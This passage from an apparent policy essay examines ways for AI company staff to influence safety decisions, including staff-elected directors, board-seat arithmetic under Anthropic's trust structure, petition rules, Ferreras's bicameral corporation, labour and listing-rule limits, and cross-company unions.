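| Petition that forces a board hearing | Any large enough group of staff | One specific complaint | Nothing, though it can delay a decision | Managers discourage signing, or staff use it to defend their shares |
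| Second chamber | All staff, who elect representatives | The range of staff opinion | Any decision that needs both chambers | Representatives ally with managers |

### A director whom staff choose

Anthropic could give employees a board seat by amending its charter to let Class E, the stock it already issues only to employees, elect a director. The seat would be fairly hard to take away because, under Delaware law, only the class that elected a director can remove that director without cause, and a class normally gets its own vote on an amendment that would weaken its rights.

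A director elected by staff would owe their duties to the company, so they could not promise to vote as colleagues instructed or tell them what was in confidential board papers. Staff would therefore struggle to judge whether they had elected the right person, because they might be unable to tell a director who argued for a delay and lost from one who had kept quiet.

Who votes for a staff board member could matter more than whether staff have a seat at all. If all of Anthropic's 5,000 or so employees voted, a candidate who promised frequent share sales might beat one who promised more testing. A nominee of the safety teams would be more likely to know which test results to distrust, but managers decide who works on those teams. Suppose the safety teams have 90 members, 50 of whom want a critic on the board. Managers could make those 50 a minority by transferring 11 of them to product work,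 without dismissing anyone. Setting the list of voters some months before the election would make this harder, though it would not stop managers from hiring less critical people over several years.

Staff could also nominate an outsider, such as an academic or someone who has left the industry. OpenAI's staff did something similar in 2023 when they suggested Bret Taylor and Will Hurd. An outsider has no job or unvested shares to lose at the company, but also lacks everyday knowledge of it.

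### How a staff seat changes a trust's majority

On a board like Anthropic's, where an independent trust elects four of seven directors and shareholders elect three, the effect of a staff seat depends on which group gives up a seat for it. At Anthropic, the co-founders control the shareholders' vote.

| Change | Trust | Shareholders | Staff | Votes needed to pass a motion | Can the trust's directors pass it alone? |
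|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 0 | 4 of 7 | Yes |
| Add a staff seat | 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 of 8 | No |
| Add a staff seat and a trust seat | 5 | 3 | 1 | 5 of 9 | Yes |
| Replace a shareholder seat | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 of 7 | Yes |
| Let staff nominate one of the trust's four | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 of 7 | No |

Adding an eighth seat for a staff director would take no one's seat, but it would leave the trust with four of eight directors, one short of a majority. Suppose the trust's directors vote together and the shareholders' directors oppose them. The trust's directors would then need the staff director's vote to act, which would give staff a veto over decisions such as dismissing the chief executive, as OpenAI's board did in November 2023. The shareholders' directors could not approve a risky release over the trust's objections even with the staff director's vote, because the board would be split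 four to four and a tied vote normally fails.

Even the power to object depends on other rules. Before its public offering, Anthropic's charter let the chief executive break ties, and under a rule like that the release would go ahead. It would also go ahead if managers could release a model without the board's consent, because the trust's directors would then need a fifth vote to stop them. Before it adds a seat, a company should therefore decide which actions need the board's approval. It should also check whether its charter guarantees the trust a majority or just four seats, because a majority on a board of eight would require five trust directors.

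Giving one shareholder seat to a staff director keeps the trust's majority. When the trust's four directors agree, the staff director's vote doesn't affect the outcome. If one of them sides with the two remaining shareholder directors, the staff director casts the deciding vote. But the founders would have to give up one of their three seats, and at Anthropic nobody could easily make them.

Letting staff nominate one of the trust's directors avoids that fight. But the trust would then choose only three directors without staff influence. Shareholders would also have three, so the staff nominee would decide every dispute between the two groups. In a crisis like OpenAI's, that nominee might well side with a popular chief executive. The trust could reduce this risk by choosing from several nominees and keeping its power to remove the one it picked.

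### Information without a vote

A board observer has no vote, so directors may accept a staff observer more readily than an employee director. Observers generally do not owe the duties that directors do, and a contract sets what they may see and repeat. Boards often ask observers to leave when lawyers give advice, because the company can lose its right to keep that advice confidential if an outsider is present. Lawyers would probably be present for much of the discussion of a serious safety incident, so a staff observer could miss much of it.

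Safety staff could have a direct line to a board committee, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. This would convey less information than a seat in every meeting, but the information would reach people who can use it. American bank regulation offers a model by requiring a large bank's chief risk officer to report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee, so that the chief executive cannot be the only person who hears bad news. The arrangement still depends on the post being filled. Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months in 2022 and failed the following March.

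A reporting line from staff to the board would have to carry details as well as conclusions. Lovely quotes an account from Anthropic's side of its negotiations with the Pentagon, in which officials offered to accept the company's terms if it deleted one phrase, about "analysis of bulk acquired data". That phrase covered exactly the kind of surveillance that most worried Anthropic. A summary saying that the two sides were one phrase apart would have been accurate, but directors would also have needed someone to explain what the phrase covered.

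The chief executive could weaken such a reporting line by appointing a compliant head of safety or cutting the pay of a difficult one. The committee would therefore need to approve the person's appointment, pay and dismissal, and meet them regularly without other executives. Letting the committee question junior researchers would also help, since a head of safety can filter information too.

A petition rule would suit staff whose complaint had failed to persuade their managers. Many listed companies let holders of between 10 and 25 per cent of the shares call a special meeting, and a company could similarly give employees the right to a board hearing if enough of them signed a petition. The threshold is hard to set. At 5 per cent, a petition at a company with 5,000 employees would need 250 signatures. Google's letters on military work would have had enough names to meet a threshold of that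 size, but the letters about safety inside frontier developers had thirteen signatures in 2024 and three in 2026.

If the board had to hear any complaint signed by a set percentage of the whole workforce, the rule would favour causes that are popular or safe to support. A company could add a lower threshold for the people closest to the risk, such as a fifth of any safety team, which would be six people in a team of 30. An outside firm could check the names and tell the board only how many people had signed. That would spare employees the pressure of a visibly growing list, which OpenAI's staff faced in 2023. The board would have to hear some weak complaints, but a rule against repeating the same complaint within six months would limit the time it spent on them.

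### Ferreras's second chamber

The sociologist Isabelle Ferreras, of the University of Louvain and Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, wants to go much further than giving staff a board seat or a hearing. In *Corporate governance for ethical AI development* (2025), she argues that protecting whistleblowers is not enough and that AI workers need a real voice in corporate decisions. She calls workers "labor investors" because they invest their work in a company as shareholders invest their money.

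Prospect's *A new model for workplace democracy* (2025) calls the design that follows from this idea the "bicameral corporation". Ferreras set it out in a 2017 book, *Firms as Political Entities*. Shareholders elect one chamber and workers elect the other. The chief executive and other top managers answer to both, and major decisions need a majority in each. Ferreras compares this with the history of parliaments, in which a chamber for property owners came to share power with one for everybody else.

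Unlike a lone employee director, a chamber of workers could stop a decision that every shareholder representative supported. At Google it could have blocked the Pentagon contract. It could also have its own staff and advisers, so its members would not depend on managers to explain a safety report.

The same power would have made the 2023 dispute at OpenAI worse for the board. Nearly all employees supported Sam Altman, so a workers' chamber would almost certainly have refused to approve his dismissal, leaving the directors no legal way to remove him. Two chambers also make every kind of change harder, including a change towards caution. If both must consent to a decision, either can block a release, but either can also block a decision to stop an experiment.

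Ferreras's theory has no obvious place for a body like Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees represent neither shareholders nor workers. If the trust kept its seats in the shareholders' chamber, workers would gain a veto over the only directors not chosen by founders or investors. A third chamber for the public would fix this in principle, but a company that needed three majorities might respond too slowly to a dangerous incident.

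A more modest proposal, which may fit AI companies better, comes from a committee of experts on democracy at work that Ferreras chairs for the Spanish government. Its proposals, in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a right to shape AI* (2026), include a collective right for workers to shape, approve or veto the introduction of AI systems in their workplace. The committee also proposes an index of how democratic companies are, which governments could use to reward or penalise them.

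The committee was thinking of workplaces that use AI for tasks such as recruitment and personnel management. Frontier developers also use AI at work, including unreleased models. If their staff had to consent before a model was used in their work, they would have a say over internal use, which a committee that reviews only releases would not cover. However, staff might readily consent to a tool that made them more productive. The proposal would also need a law, and a Spanish law would not apply to laboratories in San Francisco or London.

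### Legal limits

Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange do not count a current employee as an independent director, and normally exclude anyone the company has employed in the previous three years. Employees can still sit on boards, as chief executives usually do, but a staff director does not count toward the majority of independent directors that the exchanges normally require, and cannot sit on the audit committee. The exchanges have no such rule for safety committees, so a staff director could serve on one, which is probably where they would be most useful.

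Anthropic has more freedom than most listed companies because Nasdaq treats it as a controlled company. Adding an eighth seat for a staff director might put that status at risk, since the trust would no longer elect a majority of the board. If Anthropic lost that status, it would need five independent directors out of eight, and the staff director would not count as independent. OpenAI is private, so exchange rules do not apply to it, but its agreement with the attorneys general also requires a majority of independent directors.

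American labour law creates a different problem for staff councils and second chambers. It bars employers from dominating or supporting a "labor organization", a term defined broadly enough to include an employee committee that deals with the employer over pay, grievances or conditions of work. Congress wanted to stop companies from setting up unions they controlled in order to keep out independent ones. The rule could also apply to a well-meant safety council that the company created, paid for and could abolish.

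A council might avoid the rule by discussing only whether models are dangerous to the public, but it would have trouble keeping to that subject. For example, if a researcher told the council that managers had punished them for reporting a failed test, that would be a grievance about their treatment at work. An employee director is probably safer legally, because they take part in the board's decisions instead of negotiating with it. A petition rule is probably safer too, because it creates no organisation.

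The law also does not protect supervisors, which excludes some senior staff. A commenter on *What if AI safety employees unionised*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that people who lead a team count as supervisors only if they use independent judgment to hire, dismiss, discipline or direct others. Many influential researchers might or might not meet that test.

The rules may soon change. OnLabor's *Stanford RAs Withdraw Their Union Petition Amid Threat to Columbia* (2026) reports that the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that applies the law, again has enough members to decide cases and may reconsider several precedents under its Republican leadership. The Stanford workers withdrew their petition while a precedent protecting student employees was under threat. AI staff who want to test the limits of the law might also decide to wait.

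### What independence would cost

Whichever design a company chose, its staff representative would usually have a salary and shares at stake. Suppose an employee director owns $5 million of stock, and a six-month delay to a model would reduce the stock's value by 10 per cent. Voting for the delay would cost them $500,000.

Putting the shares in a trust would help only if the trustee sold them and bought something else. Otherwise, the director would still know what they were getting back. Alternatively, the company could fix the value of the shares on the day of the election and pay the director $5 million at the end of their term, whatever had happened to the price, so the vote would cost them nothing. But if the price fell by half, the company would be paying $5 million for shares worth $2.5 million. If the price doubled, the director would have given up $5 million to serve. Some of the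 best candidates would refuse, especially at a fast-growing company.

Recusal, which means staying out of a decision where one has a personal interest, has much smaller drawbacks. An employee director can sensibly stay out of votes on pay, redundancies and share sales. But a strict rule would go too far, because nearly every important release affects the share price, and the director would miss the votes the seat was created for. Recusal can also change the result of a vote. On the board where staff nominate one of the trust's four directors, it would leave three directors from the trust and three from the shareholders, who could then tie.

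A single fixed term, with no re-election, would free the director from having to please voters or managers. But if the term lasted three years and the director took a year to learn the job, the company would lose a third of the benefit. A researcher who spent much of the term in board meetings would also fall behind in a field that changes every few months, and gradually lose track of colleagues' work.

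Protection from dismissal would address the threat that OpenAI's staff have most reason to fear after October 2026. German law protects members of works councils from ordinary dismissal while they serve and for a year afterwards. Suppose an employee director has $5 million in unvested shares, and a similar rule reduced their chance of dismissal from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. Their expected loss from annoying the chief executive would fall from $500,000 to $50,000. But the company would find it harder to dismiss a director who had leaked its secrets. An outside arbitrator could decide such cases, but that might take months, during which the director would presumably keep their access. The protection would also not cover less obvious punishments, such as dull projects and poor reviews.

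A secret ballot is the cheapest of these remedies, since an outside firm can run one for a sum that is trivial to an AI company. It protects voters from managers and from one another. It works less well in small groups, because a unanimous vote in a team of ten reveals how everyone voted. It also doesn't address the winner's own interests once they take office.

Fixing the value of the director's shares and protecting their job would do the most for safety oversight, because the director would then have less to lose by casting a cautious vote. These remedies would also be the most expensive for a company to offer.

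### The Westminster conference

Supporters of staff representation have begun to organise around frontier developers. Baroness Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, agreed to host a conference called "AI: Worker Voice as Critical Internal Condition" at the Palace of Westminster on 20 November 2026. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI and Harvard Law School's Center for Labor and a Just Economy convened the conference. Democratic Intelligence, an organisation Ferreras co-founded, coordinated it and offered its 100 places to policymakers, employees of AI laboratories, unions and scholars.

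The organisers described the subject as "from code to boardroom" and chose speakers with experience of several of the routes available to staff. John Chadfield of the Communication Workers Union and Christopher Knutsen, a former DeepMind research manager, were to speak in the first of four sessions. Markus Anderljung of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, was to speak in the last.

The day was to end with a public pledge, with Yolanda Díaz, Spain's labour minister and second deputy prime minister, on the programme for that part. Her government set up the committee that Ferreras chairs, so her support could help turn the committee's ideas into Spanish law. A pledge by scholars and unions could also give staff at different companies a shared demand to make of their employers. But it is mainly founders, directors and trustees who can amend these companies' charters, and without their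 signatures the pledge would depend on others to put pressure on them.

### Unions that act across companies

The designs so far each work inside one company and do not slow its rivals. Some people concerned about AI safety therefore want a union whose members work for several frontier developers, and *Unions for AI safety?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out the case. Unions in other competitive industries often negotiate with many employers at once. AI workers are hard to replace, so a union could demand slower development from all the main companies together and organise strikes or slowdowns if they refused. It could also protect employees who report problems and argue for regulation with less regard for profit.

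*AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) gives a reason not to leave oversight to governments. States often have an incentive to rely on powerful companies instead of restraining them, which could explain why they have applied AI rules so unevenly. Reis argues that some AI workers are themselves geopolitical actors. Google's Pentagon contract fits this argument because the government was the customer, and employees wanted to limit its plans.

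The most common objection is that AI workers might not want more caution. One commenter on *Unions for AI safety?* had discussed the idea with people at AI companies and thought many researchers would want to move at least as fast as their leaders, because they found the work exciting, hoped to change the world or owned equity. Some had left Google for companies like OpenAI because they found Google too slow. Another commenter worried that a union slightly more cautious than management but less cautious than legislators could weaken the law through lobbying.

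The post's author replied that the important question was whether having to bargain with a union would make a company act more cautiously, not how cautious workers were on their own. The author thought it would, since unions have a long history of stopping work and improving safety, and did not know of a union that had pushed for acceleration.

That reply is only partly convincing. Bargaining adds a step at which somebody can object, but if both sides want to move quickly, they will agree to do so. Some unions have also supported things that harm outsiders. Several American construction unions, for example, backed the Keystone XL oil pipeline because it would have employed their members. A commenter on *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?*, another post on the same forum, expected AI unions to resemble those of fossil fuel workers and to want their employers to commercialise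 aggressively. A second commenter had found, from only a few conversations, that staff at major AI companies were less concerned about safety than their managers.

Those comments predate "Pacing the Frontier" and the doubts that staff voiced in November 2026, both of which give some reason to revise the comments. But staff risk little by signing a petition to a government, while a strike would cost them their pay and perhaps part of the value of their shares. The workforce could also become less cautious if, as one critic of the idea predicted, companies began to reject applicants they suspected of wanting to slow things down.

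A union might help even if its members never agreed about AI risk. Union contracts normally make it harder to dismiss people without good reason, and someone with a secure job can more easily report a dangerous model. Workers without stock, such as the contractors who review harmful content, have less to gain from rapid development and may lose their jobs to the systems they help build, so a union that included them would have different priorities from one made up of researchers.

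Organising a union would be slow. Silicon Valley's office workers have mostly stayed out of unions, though KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026) reports that AI and the government's immigration enforcement are giving them new reasons to join. An American union that loses the vote at a company gains no right to bargain there, so a union could represent staff at one frontier developer but not at its closest rival. Slowing only the unionised company might then do little except help its rival. Even where a union won, the employer would have to bargain over pay and working conditions but probably not over when to release a model.

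One commenter suggested avoiding elections by forming an association called Machine Learning Workers for Responsible AI, modelled on the groups scientists organised after the Manhattan Project. It could accept members from any company and country without first winning a majority anywhere. Its members would lack a union's legal protections, but the commenter hoped that bad publicity would deter companies from dismissing them. That hope looks optimistic, since the dismissals at OpenAI brought a great deal of bad publicity and no reported reinstatement.

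Competition law is a further obstacle. A commenter on *What if AI safety employees unionised* objected that suppliers should not collude to fix prices, whether they are companies or workers. American antitrust law, however, largely exempts unions that pursue their members' interests in pay and conditions, though they can lose the exemption if they combine with employers to restrict competition. In 1965 the Supreme Court ruled that a union had no exemption if it agreed with one group of employers to impose terms on others.

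So a union could, with little legal risk, ask each frontier developer separately for the same whistleblower protection. An agreement between the union and three companies to delay their next models would be much riskier for them, because it would restrict what the companies sell. It is less clear how a court would treat employees who stopped work at several companies over the pace of AI rather than their own working conditions. British law is stricter about joint action, since it does not protect strikes in sympathy with another employer's staff.

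A government could reduce this risk by setting the standards itself. The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* (2026) proposes industry-wide bargaining and public boards that set industry standards, to give workers more power over how employers use AI. A board for frontier developers could require every company to offer the same reporting channels and protection from dismissal, so that no company would put itself at a disadvantage by offering them. Staff would have to share the board with employers and officials, and its independence would depend on the government that appointed it.
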